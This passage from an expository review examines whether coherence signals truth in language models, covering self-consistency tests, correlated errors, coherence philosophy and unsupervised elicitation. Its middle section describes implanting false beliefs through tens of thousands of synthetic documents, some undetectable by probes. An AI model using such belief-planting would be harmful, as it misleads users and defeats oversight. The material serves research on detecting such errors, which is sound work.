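The evidence for a trend with size is therefore strongest for the 2024 models that Tan and colleagues tested, and mixed for later ones. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. To establish the trend for those models, researchers would have to give several generations of models the same questions, with carefully checked answers, and report how many of each generation's right and wrong answers were stable. Still, the low likelihood ratio that Zhang and colleagues' data imply is a good reason not to assume that a consistency test works well on a new model.

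### The consistency dilemma

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) studied whether a model approves of its own output, which is another kind of consistency. They asked a model to produce something that met a condition, then asked the same model whether the output met it. For example, a model might have to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer the new question. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and later denied that the line had all of them.

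The full tests covered 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers then used 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept to compare consistency with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed in earlier AI answers.

More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on a medical exam. Each 0.1 increase in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The researchers call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want a model that reviews its own work consistently, but consistent models may be more prone to known errors.

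The link is weaker than the name suggests. It held between models but not within them, so knowing that a model was especially consistent about one medical concept did not help predict its mistakes about that concept. With only ten models, a few unusual ones could have a large influence. The statistical evidence was also modest after adjustment for repeated measurements of the same models (p = 0.036).

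One of the 12 consistency tests, which checked whether a model would write an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorse it, accounted for much of the link. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that readily approves incomplete work would score well on such a test and might also leave safety warnings out of its medical advice. They add that their study was observational and that its set of mistakes was selective, so it does not measure the models' overall error rate.

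The dilemma is not direct evidence about capability either. GPT-4o, one of the older models in the study, was among the most consistent on several tests, and models with better exam scores tended to repeat fewer mistakes. But the study does give a reason not to use consistency to choose between similar models.

### Asking a second model

A second model can expose an error that the first repeats every time, if it doesn't make the same error itself. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 14B. If Llama also confirmed 90% of Qwen's right answers (an invented figure), its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of about 9, compared with about 1 for asking Qwen again.

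The researchers used this difference to build a better detector. They had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a classifier on the internal activity of both. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

But Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Qwen2.5 14B, and the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. The low figure may therefore reflect Llama's greater knowledge as much as any difference in the kinds of mistakes the two models make. Someone checking the most capable model available has no stronger model to compare it with.

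Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

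Later studies found similar overlap:

- GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both gave consistent wrong answers to 159 of the 4,264 items that Zhang and colleagues compared. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about 45 errors of any kind.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
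- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Some of this overlap arises because certain questions are hard for everyone or have wrong answer keys. Knowing this helps little if a hearer has only the models' answers, since two models that choose the same tempting wrong option will still agree.

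Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of open models that anyone can download was only 0.07. A less capable model may therefore provide more independent evidence, but it will also raise more false alarms. The most independent group of judges did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

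Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation can make so little difference. Let p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then:

share of false claims both accept = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

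Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, they will both accept 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead, while the correlation stays at 0.36, reduces it more, to 6.8%.

Those two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured in 15 open models, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. They used classifiers that read a verdict on each claim from a model's internal activity. Of the false claims, 9.8% were accepted by both models in same-family pairs, and 8.9% by both models in different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A hearer choosing between an accurate second model and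 an unusual one should usually prefer the accurate one.

### Questions about neighbouring facts

A tester can ask about related facts instead of repeating a question. The simplest version uses a claim and its opposite, such as Gorbett and colleagues' example of "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both contradicts itself, but one that accepts only the false claim does not.

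When two models both accepted a false claim in their written answers, they both also accepted its true opposite in 30% to 78% of cases. The remaining shared errors produced no contradiction for a consistency test to detect. Training a model to answer a claim and its opposite consistently would reduce contradictions further, whether or not it reduced errors.

*Illusions of Confidence?* uses a wider set of neighbours, about eight related questions per fact. The researchers first took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%, a drop that the model's perfect consistency under ordinary conditions had not predicted.

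Answers to the neighbouring questions did help predict errors. In one test with misleading peers, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on the facts whose neighbours it knew best and by 29 points on those whose neighbours it knew worst. The difference between these two groups showed no clear trend with size across Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

These results concern how firmly a model keeps to a correct answer. The tests covered only facts that the model already had right, so they do not show that neighbouring questions can expose a self-consistent error. A model with a false belief may answer the neighbouring questions in a way that fits that belief.

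The researchers also scored the neighbouring answers against known correct answers, which someone using the test on an unfamiliar subject might not have. But neighbouring answers can be easier to check than the original claim. A user who cannot find the date of an obscure treaty may still be able to look up whether the minister who supposedly signed it was in office in the year the model gave.

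## Whether a capable but mistaken source can stay fully coherent

A navigator can find a ship's longitude by comparing local time with a clock set to Greenwich time. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so if the clock is always four minutes slow, every position the navigator calculates is one degree too far east. The navigator can't detect this from the ship's log, because the distances between positions, the speed and the course are all correct. The navigator discovers the error only when the ship reaches a coast whose longitude someone else has measured.

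The navigator has one false belief and has drawn its consequences correctly. If a false premise is consistent with everything else a source believes, valid reasoning from it will never produce a contradiction, so a mistaken source can be fully coherent. How hard it is to stay coherent depends on how many other things the falsehood affects and how often the source must account for new observations.

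### Rival theories that fit the same observations

Two theories can contradict each other and still fit all the available evidence, which philosophers call underdetermination. In 1543 Copernicus proposed that the Earth and the other planets orbit the Sun. In 1588 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe published a system in which the other planets orbit the Sun, but the Sun orbits a motionless Earth. Let S be the arrow from the Earth to the Sun at some moment, and P the arrow from the Sun to Mars. Then:

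arrow from the Earth to Mars = S + P

Tycho's and Copernicus's systems can agree on the relative positions of the Earth, the Sun and Mars and differ only over which body is at rest, so they can predict the same place in the sky for Mars every night. In 1610 Galileo observed that Venus has a full range of phases, like the Moon. This refuted Ptolemy's older system but not Tycho's, in which Venus also circles the Sun.

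A better test was whether nearby stars appear to shift slightly over the year, as they should if the Earth moves. Tycho looked for this shift and did not find it, which he reasonably counted against Copernicus. The Copernicans replied, correctly, that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. When Friedrich Bessel measured the shift of a nearby star in 1838, it was about 0.3 arcseconds, some 200 times smaller than the errors in Tycho's best measurements. An astronomer with Tycho's data could be coherent, accurate about every planet and wrong about whether the Earth moves.

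Even Bessel's measurement did not make Tycho's system inconsistent. A defender could have matched it by making every star circle once a year in step with the Sun. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. But Tycho's defender needs a yearly motion for every star, while the Earth's motion alone explains them all. Tycho's system therefore does worse on a test of explanatory coherence, even though it can still pass a test of logical consistency.

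### Davidson's argument that most beliefs must be true

Donald Davidson thought there was a limit to how wrong a coherent believer could be. His argument, in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), starts from how anyone could come to understand a speaker of an unknown language:

1. The interpreter can observe only which sentences the speaker accepts and what is happening at the time.
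2. To get started, the interpreter must take the simplest sentences to be about whatever regularly prompts them. If a speaker says "It's snowing" whenever it rains and never when it snows, the word "snowing" probably means raining.
3. Davidson held that this is more than a practical rule, because what regularly causes the simplest beliefs also determines what they are about.
4. A speaker therefore cannot be wrong about most of these things, and a belief that coheres with the rest of the speaker's beliefs is likely to be true.

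Davidson added that even an interpreter who knew everything would have to find the speaker mostly right. Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in 1985 that this supports his conclusion only if such an interpreter exists. We cannot infer what the interpreter would find in our world just from the fact that one could exist.

In another objection, scientists remove a woman's brain tonight and connect it to a perfect simulation of her life. Her words keep their old meanings, so when she seems to wake up in her own bed tomorrow, almost everything she believes about her surroundings will be coherent but false. If she had been in the simulation all her life, Davidson could say that her beliefs were about the simulation and mostly true, but that would do little to reassure someone who wants to know about the world outside it.

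For a hearer, the word "most" matters more than either objection. Tycho and Copernicus agreed about nearly everything, including where Mars would appear, and at least one of them was wrong about the Earth. Davidson's argument doesn't show which one, because it supports ordinary beliefs as a group, not any particular theory. A source with many true beliefs can also use them to defend a false one.

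Language models are a hard case for Davidson's argument, because a model trained only on text has never seen snow. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that such models preserve coherence instead of tracking truth, and invent plausible material where their training text has little information. That would mean the causal link in Davidson's third step is missing, although it may instead be indirect, since many of the people who wrote the training text had seen snow. Ackermann and Emanuilov also deny that a model has any internal sign of what it doesn't know. That goes too far, because semantic entropy and classifiers applied to a model's internal activity both distinguish many of its errors from its correct answers.

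### What it takes to maintain a falsehood

True claims are consistent with one another because the same world makes them all true, but a false claim fits with them only by luck or through the source's effort. Suppose that a mistaken source answers questions connected with its error, and that each answer independently has a 95% chance of fitting the rest. The source has a 36% chance of answering 20 questions without a contradiction, and only a 0.6% chance of answering 100. If an accurate source never contradicts itself, the absence of contradictions gives a likelihood ratio in favor of accuracy of 2.8 after 20 questions and about 170 after 100.

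But the navigator would pass all 100, because every answer depends on the same wrong clock. More questions help only if some of them lead to facts the source knows independently of its error.

Some falsehoods run into such facts at once. Suppose someone believes that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For a planet moving at speed v in a circular orbit of radius r, and a constant k, the Sun's pull must satisfy:

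v²/r = k/r³

If someone believes that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, they must also accept that the speed of a planet in a circular orbit of radius r is proportional to 1/r, and its orbital period to r². Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 5.2², or 27, Earth years. It actually lasts 11.9, as the inverse-square law predicts (5.2<sup>1.5</sup>). To keep the belief, the person must reject the distance to Jupiter, the length of its year or the laws of motion, and each of these is connected to other claims. By contrast, a false belief about a stranger's age at death affects almost nothing else.

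A large set of beliefs is hard to check for consistency. The number of possible combinations of true and false doubles with each claim added. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. With 138 claims, it would need longer than the age of the universe. Cleverer methods often work well in practice, but the computer scientist Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. For the richer logic that mathematicians use, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method for checking consistency exists.

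Even a careful thinker can miss a contradiction. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent decades deriving arithmetic from a few axioms. In June 1902, while the second volume of this work was being printed, Bertrand Russell sent him a proof that the axioms were inconsistent. A source that passes every test of its coherence may still contradict itself somewhere nobody has looked.

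The effort of staying coherent also depends on whether the source believes its own claims. A deceptive source knows the truth, so it needs one account to act on and another to tell the hearer. It has to work out each new answer as if the second account were true, and remember what it has already said. A mistaken source has only one account, so it will not be caught by the unexpected questions that expose rehearsed liars. But a deceiver knows which evidence to avoid, while a mistaken source may head straight for it, as the navigator heads for the coast.

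### False facts implanted in a language model

Researchers can test how well a falsehood fits into a system of beliefs by implanting one. For *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote 24 false stories, each several paragraphs long with supporting details. For each story, a language model produced 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they gave other copies a persuasive instruction to believe the story, or edited the parts that seemed to store the relevant fact.

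The researchers tested how far each false belief spread with tasks that depended on it indirectly. One false belief was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to find the error in a passage, and having Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it over four turns.

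Training on documents worked best. Models given only an instruction also used the false story in their work, but often abandoned it when challenged. Editing mostly failed to produce a belief that generalized. The researchers also trained probes, classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell implanted falsehoods from truths in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | How it fared after training on documents |
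|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's original training data ends (5) | The Assad regime crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Mostly held, and the probes could not detect any of the five |
| Earlier events (5) | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Mostly held, and the probes missed three of the five |
| Technical claims (5) | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held, but the probes could detect them |
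| Claims that contradict basic knowledge (9) | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often gave way under challenge, and the probes could detect them |

The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. This inconsistency is to be expected, since so much of what the model had learned before depends on the true law that the false one is hard to maintain consistently. The probability that the original model gave to the false answers also predicted how well a model would adopt a false story, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests.

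Longer reasoning did not help. When Slocum and colleagues made another model, Qwen3-32B, think for up to about 1,200 tokens, it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it recalled that 350°F was commonly advised but still chose 450°F.

Pointing out facts that conflicted with an implanted belief rarely dislodged it, because the models reconciled the two with vague explanations. Showing them the true account in a web search result substantially weakened their belief in the false one. But a search result with the false account also swayed the original model, which had never learned the falsehood. The models seem to have changed their beliefs more because the document appeared authoritative than because they detected an inconsistency.

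Some of the challenges were also weak. In the debate about Kansas, where about 59% of voters had rejected the amendment, the challenger argued that the claimed margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow to change the law at once, although a simple majority is enough there. The false story mentioned suburban opposition in Camden County, and the challenger repeated the name without noticing that Kansas has no such county. Checking a list of the state's counties would have exposed this error, so it would have been more useful than the four turns of argument.

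The models came to hold these beliefs considerably more strongly when the documents agreed more closely with the story. Whether the documents attributed their claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none made little difference. Even labeling every document as false weakened only the most implausible beliefs. Agreement among thousands of documents could apparently persuade a model even though they all came from one source.

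These experiments do not establish that any of the models was fully coherent. Slocum and colleagues scored whether each answer fitted the false story or the true one, not whether all of a model's answers could be true together. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that training models on political conversations changed their views less on questions further from those conversations. Similarly, a model with an implanted falsehood may keep giving its old answers to distant questions.

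*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* objects that current tests cannot distinguish a model that believes a falsehood from one that is playing the part of a believer. Models instructed to pretend abandoned their answers more easily, which is some evidence that the other models were not just playing a part. But a model could have learned to play the part more thoroughly, and someone who has only its answers may be unable to tell the difference.

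Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on one false fact each. Their readings of the models' internal activity suggest that each copy still recognised other falsehoods, but not its own. The copies also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as the fictional Ondari River. Training so heavily on one subject, true or false, may have caused this. When they instead trained one model on about a thousand facts and supplied a new fact in the prompt, the model kept most of this ability, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge were still hard to implant.

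### Explanations of what a model cannot observe

A source that cannot observe a mechanism is free to explain it in any way that fits. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) makes the stronger claim that where a model can observe little, "greater coherence accompanies less grounding". The paper calls an explanation grounded if it correctly predicts what will change.

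He gave Claude Opus 4.5 two tasks in his experiments. In one, it tried to make programs run faster by adjusting how a compiler translated them, and saw only rough indicators of what the processor was doing. In the other, it tuned the training of a small image classifier and could see the error and other relevant quantities directly. In each round, the model proposed a cause, chose a change and saw the result.

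| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs (little visible) | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a classifier (much visible) | 60% | 90% |

In one case the model plausibly said that a change would speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became about 1% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%.

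The results do not support the claim about coherence, because Chacón Sartori never measured it. He treated it as constant, reasoning that the required format made every answer a connected chain of reasoning, so the results cannot show coherence increasing as grounding falls. The two tasks also differ in ways other than what the model could see, including the number of changes available and, probably, how much advice the model had read about each. A further test on the compiler task raises doubts about the headline figure of 72%, since the average success rate in that test was at most 33%, and the paper does not reconcile the two.

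The results still support the more modest conclusion that the model's explanations were right much more often when it could see the quantities they mentioned, and that a well-organised explanation did not guarantee that the model had found the cause.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics can rule out coherent error, but even there consistency alone does not show that a claim is true. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain consistent with either the hypothesis or its negation added. A proof of a claim, by contrast, shows that anyone who accepts the axioms and denies the claim contradicts themselves.

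An ordinary written proof can contain a mistake that experts miss. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years until Percy Heawood found a gap. In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each one follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by fixed rules. The program rejects the proof if any step fails, however persuasive the argument seems.

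On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error. If an author writes plus instead of minus on page 3, every later line can follow from the one before, and the conclusion can still be false.

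About 45% of the manuscripts, roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). If Lean accepts a proof of the right statement, no sign error can have affected the result. Readers of the other 400 or so have to find such errors themselves, and a capable author's fluent writing can make the errors harder to spot.

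The checker cannot verify that the formal statement matches what the author meant. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, which cannot be negative, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Someone who overlooks these conventions can correctly prove a different theorem from the one they intended. A reader still has to check the definitions and the final statement, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

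### Where coherent error has room

A mistaken source can most easily stay coherent when its claim affects little else and no observation is likely to test it. Examples include claims about what two people said at an unrecorded meeting, why someone made a decision, and what will happen in 2060. A more capable source may be right about such things more often, but when it is wrong, it can also give better reasons for its claim.

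A capable source can be wrong about a hidden cause and stay coherent, even when the results are easy to measure. A treatment can work for a reason its inventor has misunderstood, and further successes of the same kind will not correct the misunderstanding. To correct it, someone has to find a case in which the rival explanations predict different results.

In the experimental sciences and engineering, a false claim has to fit results that its author did not foresee, which becomes harder as measurements accumulate and improve. Exposing the error can still take a long time, as it did with Tycho's stars. A false claim about a well-recorded period of history is similarly hard to reconcile with the evidence if the records are independent of the source.

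A formal proof rules out such errors in a theorem, but not in its application. An engineer can prove that a bridge will stand if its steel has a certain strength, but must test the steel to find out whether it does.

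## Using coherence to choose a model's answers without labels

A consistency test checks whether a source's answers fit together. Some researchers instead search for the answers that fit together best and treat those as correct. Developers usually train a model on labels, which are people's verdicts on whether an answer is true or which of two answers is better. A model trained this way can learn to repeat people's mistakes and to produce convincing falsehoods that fool them. A search for coherence needs no labels, so researchers hope it will work on questions too hard for people to judge.

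### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for answers in a model's internal activity instead of its words. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?"

1. Write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Give both texts to the model and record its internal activity for each as a list of numbers.
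3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" lists from each "Yes" list, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the words themselves.
4. Train a probe that turns each list into a number between 0 and 1. If p is the number for the "Yes" text and q the number for the "No" text, the training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = (p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)²

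Exactly one of the two texts is true, so if p and q are probabilities of truth, they should add up to 1. The first term of the loss penalises any departure from this. A probe could make that term zero by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. If p and q are both 0.5, the loss is 0.25. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, it is 0.05, and if they are 1 and 0, it is 0.

The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gives 0 to every true text and 1 to every false one also has a loss of 0, much as swapping the accepted and rejected claims left the score unchanged in Thagard's networks. Burns and colleagues reported the higher of the two possible accuracies, but nobody could tell which one that was without labels. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle show which end means "true". Joining a true claim to a false one with "and"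 makes a false claim, so a probe with the values swapped would label the whole conjunction true while labeling one of its parts false.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's did not fall.

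### Features that are consistent but not true

Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be consistent in this way, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Suppose a probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text if the number is even, and does the reverse if it is odd. Then p and q always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is 0, although the probe's answers depend only on the number of letters and not on which text is true.

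The proof does not establish that training would ever find such a probe, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one, a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla read film reviews, and the question was whether each review was positive. The researchers added the word "Banana" to a random half of the examples and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them separated the bananas from the sheds perfectly. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead. (Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes may only have detected whether two words in the text matched.)

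In a subtler test, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies. Nearly half of the probes matched her wrong answers about companies but were still fairly accurate on other topics.

Consistency may have contributed little even when the method worked. Burns and colleagues also tested a method that ignored consistency and used only the direction in which the paired texts differed most, and it was right 70.1% of the time. Both methods seem to find whichever feature stands out most in the model's internal activity, which in a tidy set of test questions is often whether a statement is true.

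Farquhar and colleagues expected further consistency requirements to exclude the banana feature but not to solve the problem. Representing what different people and political groups believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of those sets of beliefs can be consistent. The alternative systems objection therefore also applies to the sets of beliefs represented within a single model.

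### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, relied mainly on mutual support. Their method, internal coherence maximization, uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the model can predict from one another, using this score:

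score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − number of contradictions

The constant α, which the researchers first set to 50, determines how much predictability counts.

Their own example compares honesty with lying, and writing correct code with cheating on the tests that check it. The task is to label which of each pair is more harmless. Suppose that once honesty has that label, the model gives correct code a 95% chance of having it too. If lying has the label, the model suspects that the labels are reversed and gives cheating a 70% chance. Suppose also that the same figures apply when the model predicts the first label from the second. These invented figures give four possible results:

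| Labelled "more harmless" | Probability of the first label given the second | Probability of the second label given the first | Sum of log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| Lying and cheating | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Honesty and cheating | 0.30 | 0.05 | −4.20 |
| Lying and correct code | 0.05 | 0.30 | −4.20 |

The mixed labels score badly because they do not predict each other. The completely reversed labels predict each other fairly well, and they score lower than the correct ones only because the model has already learned something about what "harmless" means.

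With 2,000 examples there are far too many combinations to compare, so the method builds up the labels gradually:

1. Give eight examples random labels and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical connection to those already labelled. The search can also return to a labelled example, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give the example whichever label the model finds more probable given all the others.
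4. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with some probability, which is smaller for larger drops and shrinks as the search continues. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search to escape from a poor set of labels.
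6. Repeat these steps from the second onwards, then train the model on the final labels.

The table shows how accurate models were on new examples after training on either the search's labels or external labels. The last column gives the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same tasks.

| Task | Search's labels | Outside labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
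| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each example) | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | Not reported |

People were right about the blog posts only 60% of the time, so the search brought out an ability that human labels would have hidden. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

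The test questions had been public for years, and the researchers could not check whether the Llama models used for the results in the table had already seen the answers. They point out that prior exposure cannot explain the assistant's results, because the assistant's training examples were not in Claude's pretraining data.

Counting contradictions mattered more for some tasks than for others. Without it, when the task was to pick the more helpful reply, the search almost always gave every example the same label, because identical labels are the easiest to predict. The researchers also made labels with as many errors as the search's, but placed the errors at random. Models learned less from these labels, and the researchers suspect that the search's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, the search's remaining errors also fit that understanding, and checking them against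 the model's other answers is unlikely to expose them.

The researchers also designed a task on which the method had to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. They told the model only that it had to judge which poem was better. The search did no better than guessing, because the model could not infer this person's taste from what it had learned about good poems.

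### Professors and political leanings

A search for coherent answers can also pick out a feature other than truth when the model does know the answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with more realistic distractions than bananas. They replaced internal coherence maximization with a method that takes less compute, in which a model labels examples over several rounds, guided each time by its previous labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, had compared such simpler methods with the original, and Canavan and colleagues report that this one produced labels of similar accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also tested contrast-consistent search and several other probes.

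In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. The researchers added a sentence attributing one of the two answers, picked at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when they added extra punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense.

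Another experiment used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement had two unrelated labels, one for whether it was correct and one for whether it leaned left or right. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better than correctness. The exceptions combined many probes. On comments from a news site, most methods' answers matched whether a comment was toxic at least about as well as whether it was sexually explicit, even when the prompt asked only about sexual explicitness.

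A set of labels that marks one side's statements true and the other side's false is easy to predict and can be consistent. A search that rewards only predictability and consistency could therefore select it.

The methods were also overconfident about questions with no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They admit that this mixture is unrealistic. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions middling ones, so nearly all the variation in scores would come from the maths. For every method that used no labels for this task, the maths contributed less than 60% of the variation. Identical scores for the two kinds of claim would give 50%.

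Several attempts to fix these problems helped only partly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a way to remove salient features other than truth from a model's internal activity before training a probe, but it did little to help with the professor's opinion. Combining many probes, or adding correct labels for easier questions, sometimes helped. In a later summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues conclude that no technique worked reliably. They warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check the results against.

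### Coherence measured against a pretrained model

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) defend these searches against the objection that they will settle on any consistent falsehood. They use a pretrained model to score a full set of answers one at a time, and they define the set's coherence as the sum of the log probabilities of each answer given the ones before it. By the chain rule of probability, this sum equals the log probability of the whole set. Their measure is therefore equivalent to the simplest one in the philosophical literature, the prior probability that all the claims are true, with the prior taken from the model.

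Choosing the most probable set of answers differs from choosing the most probable answer to each question. In one example, 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and nobody has it on only one. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips are each more popular than mayonnaise, at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose that combination. The most coherent pair of answers is therefore mayonnaise for both.

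A conspiracy theory may be very coherent, but it contradicts much of what a pretrained model has learned, so the model should assign it a low probability. Qiu and colleagues therefore argue that the search does have supervision, from the pretraining text.

Their main theorem concerns a learner with some correct labels and many unlabelled questions. The learner looks for answers that fit the labels, with a penalty for sets of answers that are improbable under some prior. The theorem gives a minimum accuracy that the learner reaches in all but a very small share of cases. This minimum is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution the true answers come from. The researchers argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available, because it has learned from the largest sample.

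The paper stresses that raising the guaranteed minimum accuracy is not the same as raising actual accuracy, and it does not compare the method with its rivals. The theorem also assumes some correct labels, which internal coherence maximization does not use. The paper only conjectures that searching for coherence alone would do as well.

A related result shows how close to the truth the prior may have to be. Let b be the number of bits needed to describe all the true answers using the prior, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of their joint probability, and let N be the number of labels. Then, with 99% probability:

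accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4b + 16.2) / N)

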